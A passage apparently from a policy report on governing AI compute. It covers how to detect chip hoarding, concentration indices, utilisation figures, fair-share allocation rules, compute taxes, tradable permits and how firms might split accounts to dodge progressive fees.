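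Critics may accuse a company of hoarding because it has a large share of the world's chips, because its chips stand idle, because it has reserved capacity that it does not need yet, or because it bought chips to keep them from its rivals. A company can do one of these without the others. It might own a quarter of all AI chips and have none to spare, while a university with a hundred chips leaves eighty of them idle. Different records would reveal each kind:

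| What people call hoarding | Records that would reveal it | What a ledger of training runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| A large share | Chip sales and leases, grouped by parent company | Each lab's share of recorded training only |
| Idle chips | A count of chips held, with activity readings for all kinds of work | Nothing, since an idle chip produces no entry |
| Capacity reserved for later | Leases, delivery dates and plans for future runs | A planned run, if the lab registers it in advance |
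| Buying to keep rivals out | Purchase contracts, refused offers, internal documents | Nothing about motive |

An auditor who subtracted recorded training from a lab's total compute and counted the rest as idle would greatly overstate the idle compute of any lab with customers. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, so at the end of that year this method would have counted the equivalent of more than 800,000 busy H100s as idle.

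Motive is even harder to establish. According to 华尔街见闻's *硅谷AI现状*, an October 2026 article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for computing power and Mark Zuckerberg declined. Yet in July, The Next Web's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026) had described Meta's reported plans for a cloud business to sell its surplus. Meta may have needed its chips when Amodei asked, or it may have wanted a competitor to go short, but its ledger entries would be the same in both cases. A competition authority could demand emails and contracts that might settle the matter, but the keepers of a compute ledger usually could not.

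### Three concentration indices

A large share is the easiest of the four to measure. Three concentration indices are in common use, and each is a single number for how unequally compute is divided among holders.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers, adds up the squares of the holders' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from close to 0, when there are many tiny holders, to 10,000 when one holder has everything. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two holders divided by twice the average holding. With n holdings sorted from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ), this works out as:

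Gini = 2 × (1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ) ÷ (n × total) − (n + 1) ÷ n

Jain's fairness index comes from computer networking, where engineers use it to check whether users get equal capacity:

Jain = total² ÷ (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

It equals 1 when all n holders have the same share and 1/n when one holder has everything, so a higher number means a more equal division, whereas on the other two measures it means a less equal one.

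Suppose four labs hold 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the chips in a scheme:

HHI = 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200

Gini = 2 × (10 + 20 + 60 + 240) ÷ 400 − 5/4 = 0.40

Jain = 10,000 ÷ (4 × 4,200) ≈ 0.60

Four equal holders would give an HHI of 2,500, a Gini coefficient of 0 and a Jain's index of 1. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, so even an equal split among four labs would exceed that level. Jain's index is 10,000 divided by n times the HHI, where n is the number of holders, so it adds no information if a scheme already publishes the HHI and n.

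Now let the largest lab switch off all its chips:

| Case | HHI | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent | 4,200 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The same shares, with the largest lab's chips idle | 4,200 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The same, but counting recorded use instead of chips held | 3,750 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| The largest lab registers as three labs with 20 per cent each | 1,800 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
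| Six labs with no chips join the original four | 4,200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

All three indices depend only on who holds the chips, so none of them changes when the chips go idle. A ledger of training runs records only use, and calculating the indices from use is even more misleading. The idle lab's share falls to zero, the other three labs' shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, and compute appears more evenly shared than before. A dominant lab can also split its identity to look like several modest labs, so shares have to be grouped by who controls them. The Gini coefficient and Jain's index also depend heavily on whether the scheme counts people who want chips but have none.

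### Owners and users

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, the five largest cloud companies own 71% of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Google, the largest owner, has around 25%. If the other four had equal shares, the five companies would contribute about 1,150 to the world's HHI, and less equal shares would increase that contribution. These data don't give an exact HHI because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners.

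The results differ if the index covers use by the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceX's 0.62 million. Among these five, the HHI is about 2,220, the Gini coefficient 0.19 and Jain's index 0.90, which is close to an equal division. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the decimals mean little. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, they would barely appear in an index of ownership.

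Google also doesn't appear to be hoarding its quarter of the world's compute. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models in June 2026 because demand exceeded capacity. A deal reported that month was for Google to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX between October 2026 and June 2029. The price in Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) comes to about $11.50 per chip per hour. A company with spare chips would be unlikely to pay that unless they were the wrong type or in the wrong place.

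### The claim that 95% of GPUs are idle

Utilisation is a second measure, and some reported figures are very low. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article, contrasts the idle chips with start-ups that cannot get compute. The 95% figure probably comes from Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud costs. Its president, Laurent Gil, said in a press release that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing."

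The quotation is based on measurements of Cast AI's customers. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) reported that GPU utilisation averaged 5% across 23,000 clusters running Kubernetes, software that distributes programs among machines. The clusters were on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) explains that they were measured before the organisations turned on its automation. These organisations all later adopted a product for reducing waste, so they may well have been more wasteful than average.

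Each chip could be busy for 72 minutes a day answering requests that cannot wait, so average utilisation of 5% also doesn't mean that 95 chips in every hundred are spare. The average also depends on how large clusters are weighted. If 99 clusters have 8 chips each and run at 4%, while one has 8,000 chips and runs at 60%, giving every cluster equal weight produces an average below 5%, but 55% of the chips' total capacity is in use. Knowles's article also mentions that organisations assign about 20 times more GPU capacity than they use, which is the same 5% expressed another way. The survey is decent evidence of waste in rented business computing, but it is not an estimate for the world's AI chips and provides very little evidence about the big training clusters.

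The best-known figure for a leading developer uses a different measure, model FLOP utilisation. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and a model FLOP utilisation of about 11%, according to an internal memo described to The Information, a technology news site. A researcher at a rival told the site that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. At 40%, xAI could have done the same useful arithmetic with about 137,500 chips. The other 362,500 were not necessarily switched off, because chips waiting for data also lower this measure.

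Publishing a utilisation figure gives people a reason to inflate it. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the low rate partly to intermittent training and slow connections between chips, and mentions that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to raise their figures. The usual check on a ledger entry, re-running sampled steps, would confirm that the repeated tests took place. Comparing fingerprints might catch exact repeats, but a team could avoid this by changing the random seed.

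### Shortage in October, surplus in December

Hoarding requires that someone else goes without, and in October 2026 many were short of compute. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes rivals forming alliances to get compute and venture-capital firms attracting start-ups by offering access to chips. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI.

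By early December, brokers were telling The Information that some AI developers were quietly trying to rent out servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One was a well-known start-up with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, according to McKay (2026) in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, and that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s.

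Prices give a mixed signal. Parekh cites an index on which the rent for a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, had fallen about 9% since early November. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports figures from the same company that put the rent at $8.92 an hour, still 40% above the $6.38 charged three months earlier, in late summer. McKay suggests that the trouble may be in how compute is allocated, not in demand for it, but adds that the price data come mostly from small specialist clouds. Poor allocation can leave one developer with too many chips on a long lease while another cannot find any for next month. McKay's explanation fits The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, a November report that companies reselling computing were finding it harder to secure enough capacity.

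These reports are evidence that some developers over-ordered, but reselling the surplus is close to the opposite of hoarding it. They also show how quickly the harm from an idle chip can change, since it keeps someone else from working during a shortage but mostly just costs its owner money during a glut.

### The case for holding a reserve

Training needs large amounts of compute at once. Suppose a lab needs 10,000 chips for a three-month run each year and 2,000 for the other nine months. If it holds 10,000 all year, its average use is 40%, even though it uses every chip during the run. Holding only 4,000 chips would give the lab as much total compute over the year as it needs, but it could not do the run on schedule.

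The lab may struggle to rent the extra 8,000 chips for only three months, because some cloud providers have started to ask start-ups for contracts of several years, up to 30% of the price in advance and a guarantor, according to 华尔街见闻. New supply is also unreliable. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists shortages of equipment and labour and slow permits among the causes of data centre delays. A lab that gives up its chips in June therefore cannot be sure of getting them back in September. Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (2026) calls holding on to them a "hoarding instinct" and argues that it feeds the scarcity people fear. A precaution that makes sense for each lab may still leave all of them with less to use.

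A lab can keep its claim on the chips and lend them in the meantime. If it leaves them idle, it gives up the $10 an hour that each can earn. SpaceX's leases show that lending can work on a large scale. Parekh explains that either side can end a lease on 90 days' notice, so a lab that knows the date of its next run three months ahead could lend 8,000 chips until then. In May 2026 xAI agreed to provide computing power to Anthropic, which had been so short of it that using its models at peak hours took more out of a subscriber's allowance (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). By November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk had warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

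Lending can't replace every reserve. Spares for failed chips have to be available at once, and a borrower halfway through a 50-day training run can't return its machines on a week's notice. Lending may also do little for smaller labs. SpaceX's biggest tenants are two of the richest AI developers, and until the November price cut smaller renters paid up to 50% more per chip than those tenants. A resale market reduces idleness but doesn't remove the concern about concentrated power.

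### A test for hoarding

A workable test has to leave heavy users alone and find chips that others could have used. It can start with a simple calculation for each holder over a quarter of a year:

unexplained idle share = (chip-hours held − used − lent − allowed reserve) ÷ chip-hours held

The scheme would open an inquiry only if all three of these conditions held:

1. The unexplained idle share stayed above 20% for two quarters in a row.
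2. Other users sought chips of that kind at about the market price and could not get them.
3. The holder had not offered its idle chips on terms that those users could reasonably accept.

The 20% is illustrative, and members would have to set it from their own data. Applied to two of the four labs in the earlier example, the calculation might look like this:

| | Largest lab | One of the small labs |
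|---|---|---|
| Share of all chips | 60% | 10% |
| Chip-hours used | 88% | 35% |
| Chip-hours lent | 0% | 5% |
| Allowed reserve | 7% | 25% |
| **Unexplained idle share** | **5%** | **35%** |

The largest lab passes the hoarding test even though the HHI is 4,200. The small lab would face questions if its idle share stayed that high, others wanted the chips and it had refused to lend them. Members may still want to limit the largest lab's power, but they would need a separate rule on shares of compute.

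Each term needs a definition that a lab can't easily stretch. "Held" should include chips the lab rents from others and chips it owns but rents out. The formula then subtracts the hours of the rented-out chips as "lent". The count of chips should come from sales and lease records, not from the lab's own entries. "Used" should cover all work, including experiments and serving customers. It should measure how long jobs ran, because a test based on model FLOP utilisation would treat inefficient engineering as hoarding. Low utilisation should still be a reason to look closer. The reserve should cover spares and runs that the lab has registered with a start date. A lab that keeps registering runs and never starts them should lose the allowance.

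A determined hoarder could still offer its chips at a price nobody would pay, but members can spot this by comparing the price with market rents. It could also fill the chips with pointless jobs, which is much harder to catch. The same tactic would protect a company that had bought chips to keep rivals out.

Even with these definitions, the test would raise false alarms:

- **Chips that cannot run yet.** A lab may have taken delivery while its building waits for power or a permit. The count should start when the chips could first have worked.
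- **Chips between tenants.** SpaceX is offering the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up for early 2027, and some may stand empty for a while. Two full quarters should be long enough to find a new tenant, unless demand has collapsed, in which case the second condition fails.
- **Capacity for busy hours.** A service that needs all its chips for six hours a day and a third of them for the rest uses 50% on average. Others could borrow the remainder only for work that can stop and start.
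- **Unsuitable machines.** xAI's first large cluster, Colossus 1, mixed several types of chip, which Tom's Hardware gives as a reason why xAI could not use it to train its own models. Anthropic could use it to serve customers, so a poor fit for the holder doesn't always mean a poor fit for everyone.
- **Confidential work.** A hospital or defence laboratory may be unable to let strangers use its machines, however quiet they are.
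- **Postponed runs.** A lab that delays training because a safety test has failed would have thousands of idle chips and a good reason for them. If the inquiry treated it as a hoarder, the next lab in that position might start the run anyway.

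## Setting fair shares and penalties

Even when nobody is hoarding, a scheme needs a rule for how much compute each member may have. The right rule depends on who owns the chips. Members who share a pool of chips can divide it as they see fit. Companies that own their chips have not given them to a pool, so a scheme can influence them only through fees, limits or permits.

### Dividing a pool

Suppose labs A, B and C share 30 chips for a day and ask for 4, 13 and 20 respectively. If the pool divided the chips in proportion to the requests, Lab C would get about 16, but it could get about 21 by pretending to need 40.

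Max–min fairness removes this temptation. It makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. *Design, Implementation, and Analysis of Fair Faucets for Blockchain Ecosystems* (Metin, 2022) describes the usual procedure. In this example, it starts by reserving 10 chips for each lab. Lab A takes only the 4 it asked for, so Labs B and C split the other 6 and get 13 each. Lab C gets 13 chips whether it asks for 20 or 200.

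Lab C can still cheat by registering as two labs that want 10 chips each. Lab A again takes 4, and the other three accounts get 8.7 each. This gives Lab C 17.3 chips in total and reduces Lab B's share from 13 to 8.7. A weighted version of the rule prevents this by reserving chips in proportion to what each account contributed to the pool. If Lab C splits its contribution between two accounts, its total share stays the same. But a university with no chips to contribute would then get only what the others left over.

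Labs also need memory, storage and network capacity, in different proportions. Dominant resource fairness looks at the resource of which each lab takes the largest fraction:

dominant share = largest value of (amount the lab receives ÷ total in the pool)

It then applies the max–min rule to these dominant shares. Suppose two groups share 1,200 GPUs and 1,200 terabytes of storage:

| Group | Needs per job | Jobs if each group gets half of everything | Jobs under dominant resource fairness |
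|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 GPUs, 1 terabyte | 120 | 200 |
| Genomics | 1 GPU, 5 terabytes | 120 | 200 |

With an equal split, the genomics group runs out of storage while 480 of its GPUs stand idle, and the language group runs out of GPUs while some of its storage stands idle. Under dominant resource fairness, each group gets 83% of the resource it needs most, and all the GPUs and storage are used.

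### Credits for lending

Neither rule accounts for earlier periods, so a lab that lends its chips this month has no claim on anyone next month. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, illustrate the problem with an example like this one. Three labs each put 100 chips into a pool. Labs A and B want 200 chips every month, while Lab C wants none in the first two months and 600 in the third.

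| Lab | Chips wanted in months 1, 2 and 3 | Max–min fairness | With credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 200, 200 | 150 + 150 + 100 = 400 | 150 + 150 + 0 = 300 |
| B | 200, 200, 200 | 150 + 150 + 100 = 400 | 150 + 150 + 0 = 300 |
| C | 0, 0, 600 | 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 0 + 300 = 300 |

All three labs wanted the same total and contributed the same number of chips, yet max–min fairness gives Lab C a quarter of what the others get. The last column follows Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, LendRecoup. Each month, a lab earns one credit for each chip it lends and loses one for each chip it borrows. After two months Lab C has 200 credits, and Labs A and B each owe 100. In a shortage, each lab's claim is its own contribution plus any credits it has or minus any it owes, which comes to 300 chips for Lab C and none for the other two.

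A designer would like a credit system to have three properties:

- Credit fairness, meaning that labs which have lent chips get priority when they want them back.
- Pareto efficiency, which here means that no chip stands idle while some lab could use it.
- Strategyproofness, meaning that no lab can gain by misreporting how much it needs.

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats labs alike whatever their names can be efficient, strategyproof and credit fair all at once. Any two of these properties are possible together. Max–min fairness is efficient and strategyproof. Having each lab keep its own chips is strategyproof and credit fair, but it wastes capacity. LendRecoup is credit fair and efficient.

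The proof is a counterexample with three labs and five rounds. In a version scaled to 100 chips per lab, Lab A needs 100 chips in the first month but reports that it needs none. It therefore counts as a lender and gains priority, which brings its total by the end to 450 chip-months instead of 400. A ledger would do little to catch this lie, because Lab A really doesn't use the chips that month. However, under LendRecoup a lab never gains from a lie in the month it tells it, so it has to predict later demand to benefit.

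Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 users over 500 rounds, using demands from a Google computing cluster's 2011 records. Under LendRecoup and ordinary max–min fairness, no user did worse than it would have done alone. Two other rules that track past use, dynamic max–min fairness and Karma, left about 36% of users worse off, although the worst-off user lost only about 4%. Those two rules produced a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served users, relative to what they had contributed. The records cover ordinary processors, and Zahedi and Freeman assumed the recorded demands were honest, so they did not test the kind of lie used in the proof.

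Credits also give labs in debt a reason to change identity. If Labs A and B could leave after the second month and rejoin under new names with their 100 chips each, their debts would disappear and Lab C would get nothing for the chips it lent. Members can prevent this by keeping an indebted lab's chips in the pool until it repays its debt.

### What British operators do

In interviews for the FAIR-Compute project, Zachariadis and colleagues found no agreed definition of fairness. Some people wanted to reward scientific merit, while others favoured equal access, national priorities or shares proportional to funding. A survey also found no agreement, but it had only ten respondents, mostly people who run or support the machines. Max–min fairness therefore settles only part of the question, because members must still agree on the weights that determine who gets more.

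DiRAC, a computing service for British physicists and astronomers, hands out credits for processor and GPU time after a scientific review. Unused credits expire every quarter, and DiRAC follows up when use falls below 50% of a small allocation or 80% of a large one. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend extending this practice to other systems. They would compare users' requests with their actual consumption and let the difference affect future priority. Penalties should be graduated and open to appeal, with a grace period for newcomers who cannot yet estimate their needs.

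The project's simulations suggest that the choice of rule matters only when chips are scarce. On real records from an American university cluster that was about 25% busy, average waits were between two and five minutes under every rule. The team then simulated a shortage using artificial workloads with a similar mix of jobs. The average wait was 113 minutes under first come, first served, and 81 minutes when the scheduler took job size into account.

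Short waits don't guarantee a good allocation. In another test, each of 500 jobs had a deadline and a scientific value. With each of three simple scheduling rules, about 340 jobs finished on time, and 65–68% of the total value was preserved. A planner given details of all the jobs in advance preserved 100%, although its average wait was nearly twice as long. Real schedulers don't have that information, and asking users how valuable their jobs are would give them a reason to exaggerate.

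Zachariadis and colleagues also simulated two linked systems, one quiet and one busy:

| Rule for moving jobs | Average wait (minutes) | Jobs moved to the quiet system | Jobs moved to the busy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moves | 127.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Send each job wherever it should finish soonest | 4.0 | 13,402 | 5,974 |
| Add a delay as a toll on moving | 18.9 | 22,466 | 739 |
| Move only to a system with spare capacity | 9.0 | 8,751 | 1,748 |

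Sharing greatly reduced waiting times under every rule. Zachariadis and colleagues prefer the more cautious rules because unrestricted moves could crowd out a system's own users, although the simulation did not measure that harm. Their figures on shortages come from single artificial workloads, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

### The cost of running the rule on a blockchain

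Public blockchains measure computation in gas. Each operation uses a set amount, the user pays for the total, and no block of entries may exceed a fixed limit. The usual max–min procedure loops through every request, so with enough users a single run would exceed that limit.

Metin (2025), in *Autonomous Dominant Resource Fairness for Blockchain Ecosystems*, avoids the loop by having users do the work in pieces. Each user calls the smart contract once to register its needs and again in the next period to claim its share. The contract keeps running totals, from which it can calculate any one user's share directly. After the first few rounds, the average costs were:

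| Types of resource | Gas to register a request | Gas to claim a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74,354 | 69,166 |
| 10 | 185,794 | 190,294 |
| 100 | 1,398,300 | 1,551,906 |

The gas used per call grows linearly with the number of resource types and does not depend on the number of users. For the forty-one institutions that keep Lab A's ledger, dividing GPUs and storage once would take about 5.9 million gas, about half the test chain's block limit of 12 million. The contract's allocations matched those of an ordinary program in all 11,800 test cases.

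These measurements come from a test chain with at most 1,000 simulated users, so they don't measure congestion or gas prices on a live network. The method is approximate and can give a user one job too few or, if the user's jobs are small, several too many. A two-step procedure suits monthly allocations but would be far too slow to decide which job runs next. The contract accepts requests only from registered users and does not check whether their requests are accurate, so somebody still has to decide who may register.

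### Charging owners for compute

A ledger of privately owned chips can be used to charge for compute, provided that its keepers or a government have the power to collect the money. The simplest charge is a flat fee, such as a fixed price per FLOP. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a related charge called a token tax, a surcharge on the use of finished models, collected at the point of sale. The tax would not directly affect a company that trained a huge model and sold nothing.

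*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares taxes on AI services, such as a token tax, with taxes on capital, including chips. In its theoretical model, a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run. But if AI eventually did all essential work, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, and a token tax would raise almost nothing. Chip owners can move their capital abroad, so Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on chips to need international cooperation.

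In a report written for an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale propose a tax on training based on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. By the 6ND formula, this product is roughly proportional to training compute. They aim to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and their example rate is deliberately prohibitive. At that rate, the tax on the model behind the original ChatGPT would have been $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of training it.

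They prefer a linear formula because a developer cannot reduce the tax by training on the data one chunk at a time. They also consider steeper formulas, which would spare small models and tax large ones much more. But these depend on knowing in advance which sizes are dangerous. If somebody managed to build a dangerous model with half the expected number of parameters, a linear tax of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion, still far more than anyone could pay, but an exponential tax might fall by a factor of a million.

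A scheme cannot cancel a company's ownership of its chips, but it can set an expiry date on allowances, as DiRAC does with its credits, so that nobody can hoard them for years and keep others out. Users would then have a reason to use up their remaining allowance on low-value jobs at the end of each quarter. If allowances never expired, several companies could save them up and try to use them in the same month, when there might not be enough chips to honour them all. Staggering expiry dates across members would reduce both problems.

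### Tradable permits

Under Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade proposal, a governing body gives each company a yearly allowance for running models for customers:

allowance = recent output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is a target for energy use per FLOP. Suppose two companies have each been using 100 units of FLOP a year, the benchmark is 10 units of energy per unit of FLOP, and the assistance factor is 1. Each receives an allowance of 1,000 units of energy. If the first company needs only 8 units of energy per unit of FLOP, it uses 800 and can sell the other 200 or save them for a later year. If the second needs 12, it would use 1,200, so it has to buy 200, become more efficient or do less computing.

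Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model always uses less compute under this system. If F is the amount of compute that its allowance covers and b is the market price of permission for one FLOP, the company chooses its compute x to maximise

−1/xᵏ − a × x + b × (F − x)

Here a is the cost of running one FLOP, and the first term is the loss, as before. The best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

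Without permits, the permit price b disappears from the formula and the company uses more compute, x. If k is 1 and a permit for one FLOP costs as much as running it, the company uses 29% less compute than it would without permits.

The size of the allowance, F, does not affect how much the company cuts its compute, because every FLOP it uses is one it cannot sell. In this model, cap-and-trade therefore works like a flat fee of b per FLOP combined with a gift worth b × F. The proof takes the price as given rather than deriving it from a limit on total compute.

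The allocation formula doesn't fix the total allowance. If every company doubles its output, the allowances eventually double too, unless the governing body lowers the benchmark. A company ten times the size of another gets ten times the allowance. Bornstein and Bedi defend this by arguing that equal allowances would force a company like OpenAI to turn users away. The governing body could reduce the assistance factor of a company that abused a monopoly, but otherwise the scheme targets waste rather than size.

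The proposal does not cover training, so it would not limit anything recorded on a ledger of training runs. Extending it to training would require a different measure of output. If past training compute earned future allowances, a lab would have a reason to train more now.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for training. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, cap their total compute and auction permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and adjust the number of permits it needed. With an invented multiplier of 0.8, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with poor safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need almost twice as many for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

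This short essay has no model or proposed figures, and Christoph is too optimistic about measurement. He compares counting compute with measuring carbon at a smokestack, but the counting rules described earlier could give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of six. He acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring. He also notes that the European carbon market started badly, with too many permits and a price crash, before regulators tightened the cap. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%.

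A cap can apply to production instead of use. *plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary on an imagined international agreement, quotes a plan to limit the growth of robot and compute production to a factor of four a year. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100 equivalents in 2032, and permits have become the main constraint on building more. According to the commentary, dividing these caps among the parties will probably be the hardest part to negotiate.

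Tradable permits alone do not spread compute more widely. Christoph expects the market to direct them to the most valuable uses, which in practice means to the highest bidders. A rich company could keep permits from its rivals by buying more than it needed. Members could limit how many permits each owner may hold, but then they would need to know who owned which accounts.

### Why progressive fees invite splitting

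A flat fee does not penalise concentration. One company with 60% of the compute pays the same as three independent companies with 20% each. To discourage very large holdings, the fee has to rise faster than the holding. One natural choice is the square of the holder's share, which is also what each holder adds to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

one holder with 60%: 0.6² = 0.36

But the holder can open three accounts and put a third of its compute in each:

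three accounts with 20%: 3 × 0.2² = 0.12

The holder has cut its bill by two-thirds without giving up a chip. In general, dividing a share s equally among m accounts gives a total of

m × (s/m)² = s²/m

so the bill can be as small as the holder likes. The same problem affects any fee that starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate. An exemption for small holders has a similar effect, even if the fee above it is flat:

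| Fee | One account with 60% | Three with 20% | Six with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the share | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flat, with the first 10% exempt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row also matters for permit schemes. Bornstein and Bedi would include only companies above a certain amount of compute, and Christoph would include only high-stakes runs, so a developer could avoid either scheme by dividing itself or its work into small enough parts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly warns that developers could get around limits on how many chips may be connected by spreading training over separate clusters. This would be hard to detect unless somebody linked the records.

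Charging for each account doesn't solve the problem. The charge would have to be at least 0.18 to stop the 60% holder from gaining by opening a second account, because splitting its compute evenly between two accounts cuts its squared fee from 0.36 to 0.18. A small lab with 1% of the compute owes a squared fee of only 0.0001, so the account charge would be 1,800 times that fee.

Squaring also magnifies counting errors. If the scheme accepts estimates up to 30% too high or too low, as the European Commission does, one small lab's squared fee could be 3.4 times that of another with identical holdings, compared with 1.9 times under a flat fee.

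### What verified ownership costs an open ledger

To charge a progressive fee, the scheme must add up all the accounts under common control before it calculates the bill. Digital signatures cannot show which accounts these are, because one company can create as many signing keys as it likes. Records of chip ownership are more useful, but a company can also control chips through leases, subsidiaries and exclusive contracts. The rules would have to specify whether rented chips count towards the owner's share or the renter's, or the scheme might charge for the same chips twice.

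These checks are manageable on a members-only ledger for the leading developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, estimates that five to ten companies in the United States are building the most advanced systems. Regulators know who these companies are and could require them to declare their subsidiaries and leases, and penalise them for leaving any out. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a start-up that is legally independent but gets all its compute and most of its money from one large company.

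An open ledger would become much less open if it had to check identities. A contributor with one graphics card may be unwilling or unable to provide identity documents. An organisation would also have to check the documents, decide which accounts belonged together and hear appeals. It could exclude people or favour its friends, and its decisions would affect every bill. If the participants trusted it to do all this, they could probably also trust it to keep the record in an ordinary database.

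Open ledgers often weight accounts by stake to limit identity splitting. A participant gains no influence by dividing its stake among ten accounts, but this method does nothing about a participant that holds 60% of the stake. Stake weighting makes an open network's rewards and votes resistant to fake accounts, but it favours the wealthy. An open network would do better to use flat fees and weights based on contribution, and to leave concentration to competition authorities, which can demand company records.

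Grouping accounts can also penalise cooperation. If each holder's fee is the square of its share, ten universities with 2% of the compute each would pay 0.004 in total. If they combined their chips for one project and the scheme treated them as a single holder, they would pay 0.04, ten times as much. The scheme could assign each university its own part of the joint holding, but a dominant company might then present its subsidiaries as a consortium of equals. Members would have to check that the partners made their own decisions.

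### Large projects and wider access

The main objection to these charges is that they would slow worthwhile projects that need an enormous amount of compute. Bornstein and Bedi report this view alongside their own proposal. They cite an estimate that regulation reduced American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2012, and describe the concern that limits on AI could weaken a country's security if its rivals did not adopt them. The growth estimate covers regulation of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a fee on compute. The security argument is stronger, because a rival outside the scheme would pay nothing and could take the lead.

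Some training runs need a large share of the chips at once, but measuring shares over a year lowers the fee for brief heavy use. A lab that uses 60% of a pool for two months and 5% for the other ten has an average share of about 14%. If the fee is the square of the average share, that lab's fee would be 0.02, compared with 0.36 for a lab that held 60% all year. Members could also vote to exempt a particular project, such as an expensive safety study, for a fixed time.

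Those who want wider access reply that size brings its own advantages, such as the ability to outdo smaller labs using ideas those labs have published. Bornstein and Bedi argue that pressure to be efficient can also help progress, citing DeepSeek, which developed cheaper methods while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. This single case counts against the idea that any limit on compute must halt progress, but it does not show what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips.

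A fee on the largest holders of chips won't by itself give anyone else access to them. A company may simply pay the fee, and if it cuts back, its surplus may be in a form or place that a university cannot use. Much depends on how the money is used. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a tax on capital reduces income inequality if the government shares out the proceeds equally, but increases it if the proceeds subsidise AI. Christoph would spend the revenue from permit auctions on infrastructure, auditing and safety work in countries that lack them. A scheme concerned with access to compute could buy chip time for small labs, which would help them more directly than charging their competitors more.

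Some researchers struggle to get chip time even when it is free. The British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that the main obstacle to expanding their services was reviewing applications, not a lack of hardware. Reviews could take 60 to 100 hours of staff time, and applicants waited months for a decision. Early-career researchers and those in fields such as medicine and social science had the most trouble with the forms and software. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a quick route for small requests, at an estimated cost of £30,000 a year, and centres where specialists help newcomers use the machines.

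## What running training networks show

Several running networks have paid strangers to train language models and recorded the payments on a blockchain. They provide some evidence of how people behave when their income depends on a contribution score, but no running network measures or divides the compute of the leading AI companies.

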